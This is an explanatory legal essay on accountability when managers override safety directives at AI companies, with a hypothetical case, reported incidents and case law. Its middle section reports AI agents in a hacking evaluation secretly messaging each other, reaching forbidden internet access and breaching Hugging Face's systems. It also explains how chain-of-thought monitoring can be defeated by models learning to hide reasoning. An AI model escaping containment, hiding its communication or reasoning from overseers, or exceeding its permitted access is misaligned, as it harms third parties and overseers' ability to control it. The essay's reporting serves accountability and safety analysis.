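# Who is legally accountable when middle managers override leadership safety directives at AI firms

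## What counts as an override, and what kinds of legal responsibility can follow?

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their boards and chief executives set rules on how staff must test models and when they may release them, but employees several ranks below decide whether a given test happens. If one of those employees skips a test and the model harms someone, no single rule in American law determines who is legally responsible. Tort law (the law of civil wrongs such as negligence), corporate law, employment law, criminal law and the frontier AI statutes that states began to pass in 2025 can all be relevant, and they do not always hold the same person responsible.

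### The chain of command and its orders

A company's board of directors holds ultimate authority and may delegate a subject to a small committee. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt new AI systems it finds dangerous (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Its chair, Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter, attends the company's board meetings and receives the same safety and security information as the directors. The committee belongs to the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which supervises the business. Under terms that Delaware's attorney general announced (Delaware News, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025), at least two of the foundation's directors, including the committee's chair, must stay off the company's board. A safety order at OpenAI can therefore come from outside the company that releases the model.

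The officers, senior executives such as the chief executive and the general counsel, rank below the board. Officers and directors owe the company fiduciary duties, which are legal duties to serve it loyally and with care. Middle managers rank below the officers. They direct other people and have real discretion, but they are neither directors nor officers. The engineers and evaluators who run the tests work under them.

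Job titles do not reliably indicate these ranks. A "director of research" usually has no seat on the board. A vice president may be an officer or may simply run a large team, depending on the company's bylaws, whether the board appointed them, and the work they do. The difference matters because much of corporate law applies specifically to officers, while other rules cover the people below them.

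A safety directive is an instruction from the board or top executives that staff take a safety step or keep within a limit. Some directives appear in a safety framework, a public document in which a frontier developer says how it will assess and limit catastrophic risk. *Corporate Governance 2026* (Fontenot, Broder and colleagues, 2026) explains that California requires large developers to publish a framework, which must cover the internal practices that ensure the company follows it. Other directives are in internal policies, such as a release checklist that outsiders never see. A directive can also be a direct order, given by email or in person. Outsiders can compare a published framework with what the company did, and a breach may make the company's public statements false. If someone breaches a spoken order, the only evidence may be what two people remember.

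### When a decision becomes an override

An override is an unauthorized decision to skip, waive, weaken or work around a directive, made by someone below the person who issued it. A manager weakens a directive by running the required evaluation with a tenth of the usual trials, for example, or by lowering the pass mark once the results are in. A team might work around a rule that covers "general release" by calling the launch a preview and opening it to a million users.

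Most of the difficulty is in deciding whether someone acted "without authority". Many rules include a procedure for exceptions, and a manager who follows it in good faith has not overridden the rule. Neither has a board that repeals its own rule, even if the repeal is unwise. An engineer who misreads a threshold may be negligent, but this is not an override either, because the engineer did not decide to depart from the rule.

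A departure from a directive is harder to classify as an override when leadership has tolerated similar departures. Under agency law, which covers one person acting for another, an employee's authority depends on what the employee reasonably believes the employer wants, based on the employer's words and conduct. If executives watched managers waive the same test at five launches without objecting, the manager at the sixth could plausibly claim permission to waive it, whatever the written policy said. The parties to a lawsuit may therefore have to argue first over whether an override took place.

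Even a chief executive commits an override by waiving the board's rule without its consent, because the board outranks the chief executive.

### An invented case

In a hypothetical case, a developer is a Delaware corporation with its offices in California. Its board has approved a rule that staff must complete two evaluations before they deploy a model more widely. A release manager reports to a vice president, who reports to an officer, who reports to the chief executive. The first evaluation goes well. The manager waives the second to keep the launch date, and the model then causes $40 million of damage to another company. The second evaluation tests for the fault that caused the damage, so the waiver is relevant to the loss.

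In variant A, the manager hides the waiver. The release record shows both evaluations as complete, and no one higher up learns otherwise until after the damage.

In variant B, the vice president knows about the waiver before launch because the manager mentions it, but neither stops the release nor tells anyone more senior.

In variant C, the chief executive has set a deadline that leaves too little time for the second evaluation, and has neither moved the date nor asked the board to change the rule. The manager has two instructions from above and cannot obey both.

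The waiver and the damage are the same in all three variants, but who knew and who created the pressure change. Variant A is the clearest override. Even how to describe Variant C is debatable, because the manager skipped the test, but the chief executive had arguably already overridden the board's rule by issuing the deadline.

### Four relations inside one word

Accountability for the waiver may refer to any of four relations, each with its own claimant, standard of fault and remedy.

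The damaged business wants to recover its $40 million, and the developer is the party most likely to be able to pay. A developer can be liable to injured outsiders through vicarious liability, which holds an employer liable for a wrong its employee committed within the scope of the job, without proof that the employer itself did anything wrong. It can also be liable for its own fault, such as careless supervision or a defective product. Fontenot and colleagues list suits and government actions that AI developers already face over scraped data, misleading statements about AI capabilities and risks, biased hiring systems, and defective products that allegedly induced violence, suicides and addiction. A court may also add punitive damages, a sum beyond the loss itself, to punish the defendant. In California, whether an employee's malice exposes the employer to punitive damages can depend on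 whether the employee was a managing agent, meaning someone with substantial discretion over corporate policy.

The same business could instead, or in addition, sue the release manager, the vice president or the chief executive personally. Such a suit concerns an individual's responsibility to outsiders. Few employees could pay a $40 million judgment, but the prospect of being sued directly affects what a manager is willing to sign.

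Individuals also answer to the company, which can discipline or dismiss the release manager and in principle sue. Directors and officers have fiduciary duties, including a duty of oversight, also called the Caremark duty after a 1996 Delaware decision. It requires them to make a good-faith effort to set up a reporting system and respond to the warnings it produces. In disputes about this duty, bad faith means knowingly disregarding one's duties, not just being careless or using poor judgment. A red flag is a warning clear enough that ignoring it implies bad faith. Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine*, an essay on AI systems that modify themselves, gives an example for a chief technology officer: an internal report that a system has begun erasing its own logs is never passed on to the board's risk or audit committee.

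Boards rarely sue their own members, so the law lets a shareholder bring a derivative suit, a lawsuit on the company's behalf, usually against its directors or officers. Any money recovered normally goes to the company, not to the business that lost $40 million, even if that loss prompted the suit.

Finally, the state can hold the company and the people in it accountable. Attorneys general and regulators can seek fines and court orders, and prosecutors can bring criminal charges. Because the developer's two-evaluation rule is company policy, not law, these officials would have to identify a statute that the waiver, or something connected with it, violated.

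A compliance program is a company's system for preventing, detecting and punishing violations of law by its own people. The US Sentencing Guidelines, which federal judges consult when they sentence a convicted company, give some credit for an effective program. The guidelines also define "substantial authority personnel" as people with substantial discretion in acting for an organization. This category can include middle managers, such as plant managers and sales managers, as well as executives. Under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, a court can convict an individual who had the power to prevent certain public-welfare offenses, such as the sale of adulterated food or drugs, even without proof that the person knew of them.

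One waiver can have legal consequences in all four relations. In the same year, the developer might settle with the damaged business, dismiss the manager, face a derivative suit over its board's conduct and receive a regulator's demand for documents. The outcome of one dispute does not decide the others. An outsider may need to prove only carelessness, whereas a shareholder who alleges a failure of oversight must plead specific facts that suggest bad faith.

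### Which company, and which state's law

Under the internal affairs doctrine, American courts generally apply the law of the state of incorporation to disputes among a company, its directors, its officers and its shareholders. But a business that was harmed would sue under the tort law of a state connected with the harm or the parties, the manager's employment rights depend largely on where the manager works, and regulators enforce their own statutes. For a Delaware company in San Francisco, Delaware law defines what directors and officers owe the company, while California law may well govern much of the rest.

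| Developer | Company at the top | State | As of |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation under the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation | Delaware, for both | October 2025 |
| Anthropic | Anthropic, PBC, a public benefit corporation | Delaware | October 2026 |
| Google | Alphabet Inc. | Delaware | 2025 |
| Meta | Meta Platforms, Inc. | Delaware | October 2026 |
| Microsoft | Microsoft Corporation | Washington | 2025 |
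| SpaceXAI | Space Exploration Technologies Corp. (SpaceX) | Texas | September 2026 |

The dates matter because companies can change their state of incorporation. SpaceX left Delaware for Texas in 2024, and its *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the quarter to September 30 lists Texas as its state of incorporation. In February 2026, SpaceX acquired the parent of Elon Musk's company xAI. *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (Moon, 2026) reported the new name in July, and *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive* (Chu, 2026) reported that Musk announced another change, to SpaceXSI, in October. Nevada may also be involved. SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk confirms SpaceX has acquired xAI* (2026) noted that Nevada records at the time of the acquisition listed SpaceX as xAI's "managing member", the usual term for the owner that runs a limited liability company. Texas law governs the duties of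 SpaceX's own directors, and Delaware decisions do not bind a Texas court.

Unlike the other four companies, OpenAI Group and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose directors must weigh more than profit. Anthropic states in its *Form S-1* (2026), the registration statement for its planned share offering, that it must balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in its charter, which is the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Delaware's statute gives those affected people no right to sue over the balance. Only shareholders can sue, and they must hold at least 2 percent of the company's shares. In a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million are enough if that is less than 2 percent.

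OpenAI accepted a stricter term in its agreement with the California Attorney General (2025), under which the company's charter must require the board to consider only the mission, and not stockholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that follows the restructuring, regards this as the most important of the 20 concessions that California and Delaware obtained. The restriction binds the directors, not a release manager who waives a test for commercial reasons, so its effect on that manager's decision depends on the board's orders and whether anyone enforces them.

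Who picks the directors also matters, most of all in variant C, where the board would have to confront its own chief executive. At Anthropic, an independent body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust can generally elect a majority of the board. Once the offering closes, a company owned by the co-founders will hold 50.1 percent of the vote on most other matters, including the remaining seats. At Meta, holding companies tied to its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had about 56.1 percent of the voting power in October 2026, according to Meta's *Schedule 14C* (2026), a notice to shareholders. Musk is chief executive, chief technical officer and chairman of SpaceX, which told investors in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1* (2026) that he would be able to control the election of its directors. If a deadline he set left no time for a safety test, the directors who had to respond would depend on him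 for their seats.

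## What is known about safety rules being overridden inside AI companies?

Six episodes from 2022 to 2026 show in some detail how safety rules failed at xAI, Microsoft and OpenAI. Only one clearly involved an employee bypassing a rule that the company says it wanted kept. In the others, a partner company went ahead without approval, staff had no clear rule to apply, nobody realized a rule was being broken, or executives wanted to move faster than their employees did. This matters legally because a company that blames a disobedient manager has to identify both the order and the disobedience, and most of these episodes lack one or the other.

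### Deliberate circumvention

On May 14, 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began telling users of the social network X about "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions about unrelated topics such as baseball. xAI said in a post on X the next day that someone had changed Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a user's question, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14. The new text directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. According to xAI, the change violated its internal policies, and whoever made it had circumvented the company's code review process, in which a colleague checks a change before it takes effect.

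Of the six episodes, this one comes closest to an override in the sense used here, because someone bypassed an existing rule and the company disowned the result. xAI then began publishing Grok's system prompts, promised further checks to stop employees from changing them without review, and said it would set up a round-the-clock monitoring team.

xAI did not name the person who inserted the instruction, give their rank, explain how they got past the review or say whether it had disciplined them. Its description would fit a junior engineer with too much access or a senior manager who told the reviewer to stand aside. The motive is also unknown, but Elon Musk, who ran xAI, had publicly made similar claims about South Africa, so the person may have expected his approval. That would not excuse skipping the review, but a lawyer for the employee would raise it in any dispute over authority. The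 instruction concerned political speech, not catastrophic risk, but anyone who could insert it without review could presumably have deleted a safety instruction the same way.

Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India in 2022 also seems to have been deliberate, though here a whole company went ahead. Microsoft and OpenAI had set up a joint Deployment Safety Board, whose processes date from 2021. According to Microsoft, the two companies defined capability thresholds, and any model that reached one needed the board's review before its first release or its use in a further product. Microsoft lists GPT-4 among the models the board reviewed. Journalists later reported that the India test started too early, which is possible even if the board reviewed the model at some point.

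In April 2026, *The New Yorker* published the fullest account of Microsoft's GPT-4 tests in India. According to Madhyamam Online's summary, *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, Microsoft ran the model in its Bing search engine on real users without their knowledge and without the joint board's clearance. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test. Microsoft spokesperson Frank Shaw at first told The New York Times that the tests had not involved GPT-4, but the company later confirmed that they had.

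None of these accounts identifies who at Microsoft approved the test. It could have been a product manager in a hurry or an executive who had considered OpenAI's objection and rejected it. If it was the executive, nobody at Microsoft disobeyed a superior. The company broke an arrangement with OpenAI, and any remedy OpenAI had would come from the contract between them.

### Local judgment under an unclear rule

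The earlier Grok episode looks similar to the one in May but is harder to classify. In February 2025, users found that Grok's system prompt included an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder who led engineering there, replied on X that an employee had made the change thinking it would help, without asking anyone at the company to confirm it. He added that the employee had come from OpenAI and had not yet fully absorbed xAI's culture, that Musk had not been involved, and that xAI had reversed the change as soon as people pointed it out.

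Babuschkin complained that the employee had not asked, but cited no written rule that required asking. In May, xAI referred to an existing code review process, which leaves open whether that process covered prompt changes in February. If it did, the employee broke it; otherwise, the employee misused discretion that the company had left open. xAI reversed the change, but a company has a weaker case for calling a decision unauthorized if it merely disliked the decision than if it had forbidden it beforehand.

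A far more consequential judgment came in the summer of 2026, before AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking ability with an evaluation named ExploitGym. It kept them away from the internet and had switched off certain safeguards so that the results would show what the models could really do. The agents began leaving one another notes in an internal store of software packages, which became a kind of message board. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI sets out what its staff noticed and what they did about it:

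| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI knew | What they decided |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Around May 26 | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and instances of forbidden internet access | OpenAI describes no decision |
| June 27 | Responders traced a scan of the internal network to ExploitGym and saw agents using the package store as a message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
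| July 5–6 | Responders found an administrator-level compromise of the package store | Staff took the store offline, rebuilt it with tighter limits and reported a flaw to its developer |
| July 7 | The same | Cybersecurity evaluations resumed |
| July 17 | Hugging Face had announced a breach, which OpenAI did not yet connect with its own agents | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the breach affected its data |
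| July 19–20 | A new alert led to evidence that OpenAI's agents were involved | Staff stopped the evaluation and informed Hugging Face |
| July 25 | The research model had driven most of the intrusion | OpenAI stopped all training and use of that model |

The on-call staff gave their advice on June 27, two weeks before the break-in of July 11 to 13. OpenAI does not claim that they broke a rule by giving it, and does not say who, if anyone, above them considered it. The company's planned fixes suggest that its rules were vague in June. It is writing down which kinds of model behavior staff must escalate, and it intends to clarify who has the right to pause or end an activity when a model misbehaves.

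The responders' reasoning is not public. They may have expected an evaluation of hacking ability to produce signs of hacking, and so taken an alert about a network scan as a normal part of the test. If so, they misinterpreted the alert, possibly negligently, but did not override a safety rule.

OpenAI has since changed how it responds to the most serious alerts from its monitors. The teams on call now have 30 minutes to establish that such an alert is false, and if they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Staff now need a reason to continue, whereas before they seem to have needed a reason to stop. A manager who lets a run continue without such a reason will find it much harder to describe the choice as a judgment call.

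### Lost information

At least two groups inside OpenAI had seen the message board before staff repaired the package store on July 5 and 6. The internal team saw it about six weeks before the repair, and the on-call responders saw it eight days before. Yet OpenAI says that at the time of the repair, neither the board's existence nor the significance of the agents' communication was "apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response".

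OpenAI does not say whether the internal team reported what it saw, or to whom. The information may have stopped with the team, or with someone who received a message and did not understand it. An employee who never reported a warning has perhaps failed the company, while a leader who received one and did not act would have to answer for that. OpenAI's account establishes only that leaders approached the July repair without knowing something that some of their colleagues knew.

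The missing fact probably affected the outcome, because leaders who understood that the agents were cooperating might have kept the evaluations off for longer. Staff fixed the weaknesses they knew of and restarted the evaluations on July 7. By the next day, agents had reached the internet again and found a new way to leave one another notes. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. It also calculates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

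Within two months, the political consequences included a US Senate investigation of OpenAI, which was under way by September 10, according to International Business Times' *Concerns About The Dangers Of AI Are Growing* (2026). A week later, International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Hid Mistakes And Used Credentials Without Permission* (2026) reported that the company had introduced a formal process to investigate and publicly disclose unexpected or concerning behavior by its models.

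OpenAI's reasoning-reward error, which it disclosed in May 2026, also involved information that the right people lacked. Many current models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Staff and automated monitors read it for signs that a model is planning something it should not. If training penalizes a model for reasoning that looks bad, the model may learn to hide the reasoning and keep the behavior, and this monitoring would no longer work. OpenAI therefore had a practice of not penalizing misaligned reasoning during reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards. Traders Union's *OpenAI discloses accidental chain of thought grading affecting released AI models* describes this practice as a commitment.

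In some training runs for models that OpenAI later released, the graders, which are language models that score another model's work, had access to the chain of thought as well as the answer, contrary to the company's practice. Nobody appears to have decided to allow this. OpenAI found the error only after it built a system to detect such grading automatically and ran it over past training runs, according to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. ("CoT" and "RL" stand for chain of thought and reinforcement learning.) Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, reviewed OpenAI's analysis at the company's invitation.

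The direct damage was probably small. The affected grader scored about 1.5 percent of the training attempts of GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of the released models. OpenAI found no substantial effect on the graders' scores from seeing the reasoning, and no substantial drop in how useful the models' reasoning was for monitoring. It repeated the training of another model, GPT-5.4 Instant, without the error and got the same monitoring score, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking. Redwood Research's reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI, and judged that the evidence removed about 80 percent of the additional concern the news would otherwise have caused. The reviewer still saw a roughly 3 percent chance that the training had taught the models to leave worrying things, such as misaligned goals, out of their written reasoning. OpenAI's tests could have missed an effect confined to such rare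 cases.

Anthropic made the same error, apparently on a larger scale. Its graders saw the chain of thought in 8 percent of the reinforcement learning episodes for three models, Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Defiant staff are an unlikely explanation when two competitors independently break the same rule by accident. Training a large model involves many settings, and a rule about what graders may see has no effect unless someone checks the settings against it. Redwood Research was less concerned about this mistake than about whether companies can reliably prevent similar ones before they affect several models. A related legal question is how long a company can leave a rule unchecked before it is at fault for not checking.

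Information can also fail to reach a company's board. In the Indian case, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not tell the nonprofit board that supervised him. thezvi's *OpenAI #16* quotes *The New Yorker*'s account of how one director, Tasha McCauley, found out. As she was leaving a board meeting, an employee asked if she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had spent many hours briefing the directors without mentioning it. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, recalled that the matter "just was kind of completely ignored".

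What Altman knew at the time is less certain. Madhyamam Online reports both that OpenAI advised against the test and that its leadership was not told of the deployment. Both can be true only if the people who gave the advice were not the leadership, or did not learn that Microsoft had gone ahead. Other evidence also suggests that the board was poorly informed that winter. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a DeepLearning.AI summary of an excerpt from Keach Hagey's book on OpenAI, says Altman told the directors that the joint safety committee had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, another director, later learned that it had approved only one.

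Windows Central, drawing on The Wall Street Journal, describes the test as a major breach of confidence. Former insiders later testified about it in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. CryptoRank's report on the testimony lists the Indian deployment among the reasons the board briefly fired Altman in November 2023. McCauley testified that Altman had not been forthcoming enough for the board to do its job. Another witness, the former OpenAI researcher Rosie Campbell, wanted the company to have safety processes that people "know are being followed reliably", even though the model posed no major risk. Her point is a fair answer to anyone who dismisses the breach because GPT-4 turned out to be fairly harmless, since the board was supposed to find that out before the test and nobody could be sure of the answer in advance.

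### Pressure from above

In September 2026 The New York Times reported a dispute at OpenAI in which employees were more cautious than executives. According to the article, as reprinted in Business Standard under the title *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), two employees emailed top executives months before the Hugging Face incident with concerns that OpenAI was not adequately monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees told the newspaper that OpenAI added no security protocols in response.

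The newspaper's reporters saw the messages, so the exchange itself is hard to dispute. The claim that nothing changed afterward comes from the two employees, who spoke without the company's authorization. Independent security researchers said they had found flaws that exposed OpenAI's internal communications, and that the company had initially disregarded their reports too.

According to an AI-generated summary above The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on the issues that people report to it. This defense is general, and the summary includes no specific answer on release dates.

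OpenAI's technical report partly supports the two employees. In it, the company acknowledges that its monitoring of models' reasoning had historically focused on internal coding use and less on research work such as the evaluations, which is close to what the employees had complained about. However, the link between the executives' answer and the break-in is weaker than the sequence of events suggests. The model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so it cannot have been rushed through testing to meet its own release deadline. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also involved, and the executives' hurry may have affected the testing environment as a whole. The published evidence is not enough to establish whether that hurry contributed to the break-in.

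Nothing published shows that the executives broke a board rule, either. If the board had required more monitoring and the executives had dropped it to meet a deadline, the case would resemble variant C of the invented case, where the deadline was impossible. If the board had required no such monitoring, the decision was the executives' to make, and they would have to defend it as their own rather than blame a manager.

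### How often was a cautious leadership defied from below?

| Episode | Type of failure | Did someone below defy a cautious leadership? | Main source of the account |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 test in India, 2022 | Deliberate circumvention, then lost information | Not on the known facts: a partner company went ahead | Journalists, witnesses in court, Microsoft's confirmation |
| Grok, February 2025 | Local judgment | Possibly, if a review rule already applied | xAI |
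| Grok, May 2025 | Deliberate circumvention | Yes, according to xAI | xAI |
| Reasoning rewards, disclosed May 2026 | Lost information | No: nobody chose to break the rule | OpenAI, with Redwood Research's review |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Local judgment and lost information | No known order to stop | OpenAI |
| Ignored warnings, reported September 2026 | Pressure from above | No: the employees wanted more caution | The New York Times |

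Only one of the six cases is a clear override, and even there the person may not have been a manager. The record is also a poor guide to how often overrides happen, because it includes only episodes that came to light. Users saw Grok's strange answers. Hugging Face announced its breach before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI discovered the reasoning-reward error because it was looking for that exact fault. If a manager quietly waives a test on a model that then harms nobody, outsiders will see no sign of it, and the company may not either.

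Companies also choose how to describe their failures. In both of its incidents, xAI blamed an unnamed employee who acted alone. That explanation is convenient for a company because it presents the leadership as a victim of the breach, and outsiders cannot test it without knowing who the employee was and what their superiors had told them. OpenAI published far more about the Hugging Face incident and brought in the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings, in part as an adviser to its lawyers. It also worked with Redwood Research and METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, but they were asked to assess how the models behaved. The account of which employees knew about the message board, and what their leaders did not know, comes from OpenAI itself.

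Redwood Research was unusually frank about this dependence. Before publication, OpenAI added answers to Redwood's main questions except the scale of its training, which is commercially sensitive and which Redwood considered the most important missing fact. Redwood still wrote that the analysis would not convince a reader who assumed that OpenAI had selected its evidence to reassure. A plaintiff's lawyer or a regulator has to start from something like that assumption. Of the six episodes, only the Indian test is known to have come up in court testimony, more than three years after it happened and in a lawsuit about something else.

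## Is the company liable when its manager disobeyed orders?

xAI attributed both Grok incidents to an employee who acted without approval. Even if true, an explanation like that seldom spares a company from compensating the people it harmed. Under American tort law, an employer generally pays for the wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, whether or not they followed its instructions. Federal criminal law has a similar rule. Disobedience helps the company mainly when a court is deciding whether to add punitive damages, and in states whose criminal codes require fault near the top of the company.

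### Compensation for the damage

To recover its $40 million from the developer through vicarious liability, the damaged business in the hypothetical case must show that the release manager was the developer's employee and committed a tort within the scope of that employment.

To decide whether someone is an employee, courts often start from the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), a statement of common-law rules that influences judges but does not bind them. Section 7.07 defines an employee as someone whose manner and means of work the employer controls or has the right to control. The release manager clearly qualifies. An outside testing firm might not, and neither would a partner company, such as Microsoft in the Indian GPT-4 test.

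The tort would most likely be negligence. As Htin explains in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, courts often judge carelessness with the Learned Hand formula. A party is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the burden of a precaution, P the probability of the harm and L the size of the loss. Suppose the second evaluation would have caused a delay costing $500,000 and had a 5 percent chance of catching a fault that would cause a $40 million loss. The expected loss is $2 million, so waiving the test was negligent. At a 1 percent chance, the expected loss is $400,000, and on this formula the waiver was not negligent. The developer would then not be vicariously liable, even though the manager broke the same rule.

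A manager who breaks a company rule has not necessarily committed a tort, because a company can set itself a stricter standard than the law does. Still, courts often let a jury treat the rule as evidence of what a careful person would have done.

Many courts also reject negligence claims for purely financial loss. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), California's Supreme Court rejected claims by businesses that had lost income because of a gas leak but suffered no injury or property damage. A business whose equipment the model damaged would have a much better claim than one that only lost sales. If the business was the developer's customer, their contract may also limit what it can recover.

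Most disputes about disobedience concern the scope of employment. Under section 7.07, employees act within it when they perform assigned work or engage in conduct that the employer has the right to control. They act outside it when they pursue an independent course of conduct without intending to serve any purpose of the employer. Deciding whether a model is ready for release is the release manager's assigned work, and the manager waived the test to keep the company's launch date, so the waiver was within the scope of employment even though it was a bad way to do the job.

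In *Aaron Engler v. Gulf Interstate Engineering Inc* (2012), the Arizona Supreme Court held that an employer was not vicariously liable for an employee on a work trip who injured a motorcyclist while driving back to his hotel from dinner. The court found that the drive was outside the scope of employment because it did not further the employer's purposes and the employer had no right to control it. Similarly, a release manager who disabled a test to help a friend at a rival company would probably be acting outside the scope of employment under section 7.07.

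In New York and California, a company can be liable even when its employee disobeyed orders. New York courts use a test from *Riviello v Waldron* (1979), which asks whether employees were doing the employer's work, however irregularly and "with what disregard of instructions". California goes further and does not require any intention to serve the employer. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 3720. Scope of Employment* (2025), a model jury instruction, conduct is within the scope of employment if it is reasonably related to the employee's tasks or reasonably foreseeable in light of the business. A companion instruction, *CACI No. 3722. Scope of Employment* (2025), adds that wrongful conduct can qualify "even if it breaks a company rule or does not benefit the employer".

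In negligence, a harm is foreseeable if it is likely enough that a prudent person would guard against it. California's foreseeability test for vicarious liability is easier to meet. An employee's conduct is foreseeable unless it is so "unusual or startling" that it would be unfair to count the loss as a cost of the business. A manager cutting a safety test to meet a deadline is not that unusual, so the conduct is foreseeable under this test.

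The rule exists because businesses create risks through the people they employ, including the risk that some will ignore orders. If a prohibition were enough to avoid liability, every employer would forbid carelessness and leave victims to sue employees who cannot pay. The Restatement requires employees to obey lawful instructions, so the release manager has probably wronged the developer too, but that does not reduce what the damaged business can recover.

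The claim and the compensation are the same whether the manager hid the waiver (variant A), the vice president knew of it (variant B), or the chief executive's deadline prompted it (variant C). In variants B and C, the business could accuse more people of negligence, but it could collect its $40 million only once.

### Criminal conviction despite contrary orders

Skipping the second evaluation is not a crime in itself. But suppose that in variant A the developer is selling the model to a federal agency, and the manager sends the agency the release record that falsely shows both evaluations as complete. Knowingly making a material false statement to a federal agency is a crime, so prosecutors could charge both the manager and the developer, even though the manager also deceived the developer's leaders.

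The basis for charging the company is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *New York Central and Hudson River Railroad Company v. United States* (1909), which involved a middle manager. Fred Pomeroy, the railroad's assistant traffic manager, helped arrange secret rebates on sugar shipments from New York to Detroit. The published rate was 23 cents per 100 pounds for most of the period, and the favored customer paid 18 cents. A jury convicted both Pomeroy and the railroad, and the court fined him $6,000 and the railroad $108,000.

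The railroad's lawyers argued that a fine on the company punished innocent shareholders. The Court upheld the conviction, reasoning that companies already paid damages for their agents' torts, even torts "against the express orders of the principal", and that Congress could extend the principle to crime. However, the statute itself treated an employee's act as the railroad's. Pomeroy also wasn't defying the railroad, since the rebates came out of its funds and kept a customer from shipping by water instead.

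In *United States v. Hilton Hotels Corporation* (1972), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, considered a case in which an employee had actually disobeyed orders. Hotels in Portland, Oregon, had agreed to favor suppliers that contributed to an association promoting the city for conventions, and to buy less from the others. The company that appealed, Western International Hotels, had a policy of choosing suppliers only on price, quality and service. Its Portland manager and his assistant testified that they had twice told the hotel's purchasing agent to stay out of the boycott. The purchasing agent confirmed this, but admitted that he had threatened a supplier anyway because he was angry at its representative.

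The court upheld the company's conviction under the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust statute. It reasoned that owners press managers for profit, managers pass that pressure on to their staff, and the staff are then unlikely to take seriously a general reminder to obey the law. The company also keeps the profits of a violation, and it is often hard to identify the employees responsible. Convicting the company gives its owners and managers a reason to enforce their orders. The court also held that the jury's acquittal of the Portland manager was no reason to overturn the company's conviction.

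Defense lawyers have since been encouraged by a sentence in the opinion saying that the company could not escape liability by issuing general instructions without enforcing them "by means commensurate with the obvious risks". The court did not create a defense for companies that do enforce their instructions, though the sentence could imply one. Its stated rule covers acts contrary to "express instructions" and makes no exception for serious enforcement. In *United States v. Beusch* (1979), the same court gave such instructions a smaller role, allowing jurors to consider them when deciding whether the employee was acting to benefit the company.

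The federal appeals court in New York reached a similar position in *United States v. Ionia Management* (2009). Crew members on a tanker that Ionia managed had discharged oily waste at sea through a bypass hose and falsified the ship's records. Ionia argued that prosecutors should have to prove that it lacked an effective compliance program. The court held that they did not, though a program may be relevant to whether the crew acted within the scope of their employment. A company is most likely to get credit for its program from the prosecutor who decides on charges and the judge who sets the sentence.

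Hasnas (2010), in *The Discordance of New York Central Jazz*, calls the 1909 decision a serious mistake because punishing one party for another's crime contradicts the ethical basis of criminal law. He concedes that federal courts have consistently followed it. His objection is strongest in variant A, where the leaders issued a sensible rule and the manager lied to them. The Ninth Circuit's reply is weaker there than in variant C, where the pressure came from the chief executive. Even in variant A, though, the leaders could have chosen not to let one employee both waive a test and certify it as complete.

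### Knowledge spread among employees

Many offenses require knowledge, which in a large company may be split among employees so that none of them knows enough. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer had withdrawn more than $10,000 in cash on 31 occasions, each time by handing a teller several checks for smaller amounts. The bank had to report cash withdrawals above $10,000 but did not report these. The trial judge told the jury that if one employee knew one part of the reporting requirement, a second knew another part and a third knew the rest, the bank knew all of it. The jury convicted the bank, and the appeals court upheld the verdict. It reasoned that companies divide up knowledge along with work, and should not be able to avoid liability by doing so.

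The rule would matter to the developer if knowledge of the relevant facts were split among employees. Suppose an engineer knows nobody ran the second evaluation, a contracts officer knows the agency requires it, and a third employee, who knows neither fact, sends the false record. If a court combines what the three knew, the developer knowingly made a false statement even though no individual did.

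Critics object that adding up innocent pieces of knowledge does not produce a guilty mind. The engineer may have assumed that the test was optional, and the contracts officer may have assumed that someone had run it. Knowledge also differs from intent, and the bank's offense required willfulness. The appeals court based its finding of willfulness not only on combined knowledge but also on evidence that the bank had been flagrantly indifferent to its duty. Some commentators therefore read the decision as a case about deliberate ignorance.

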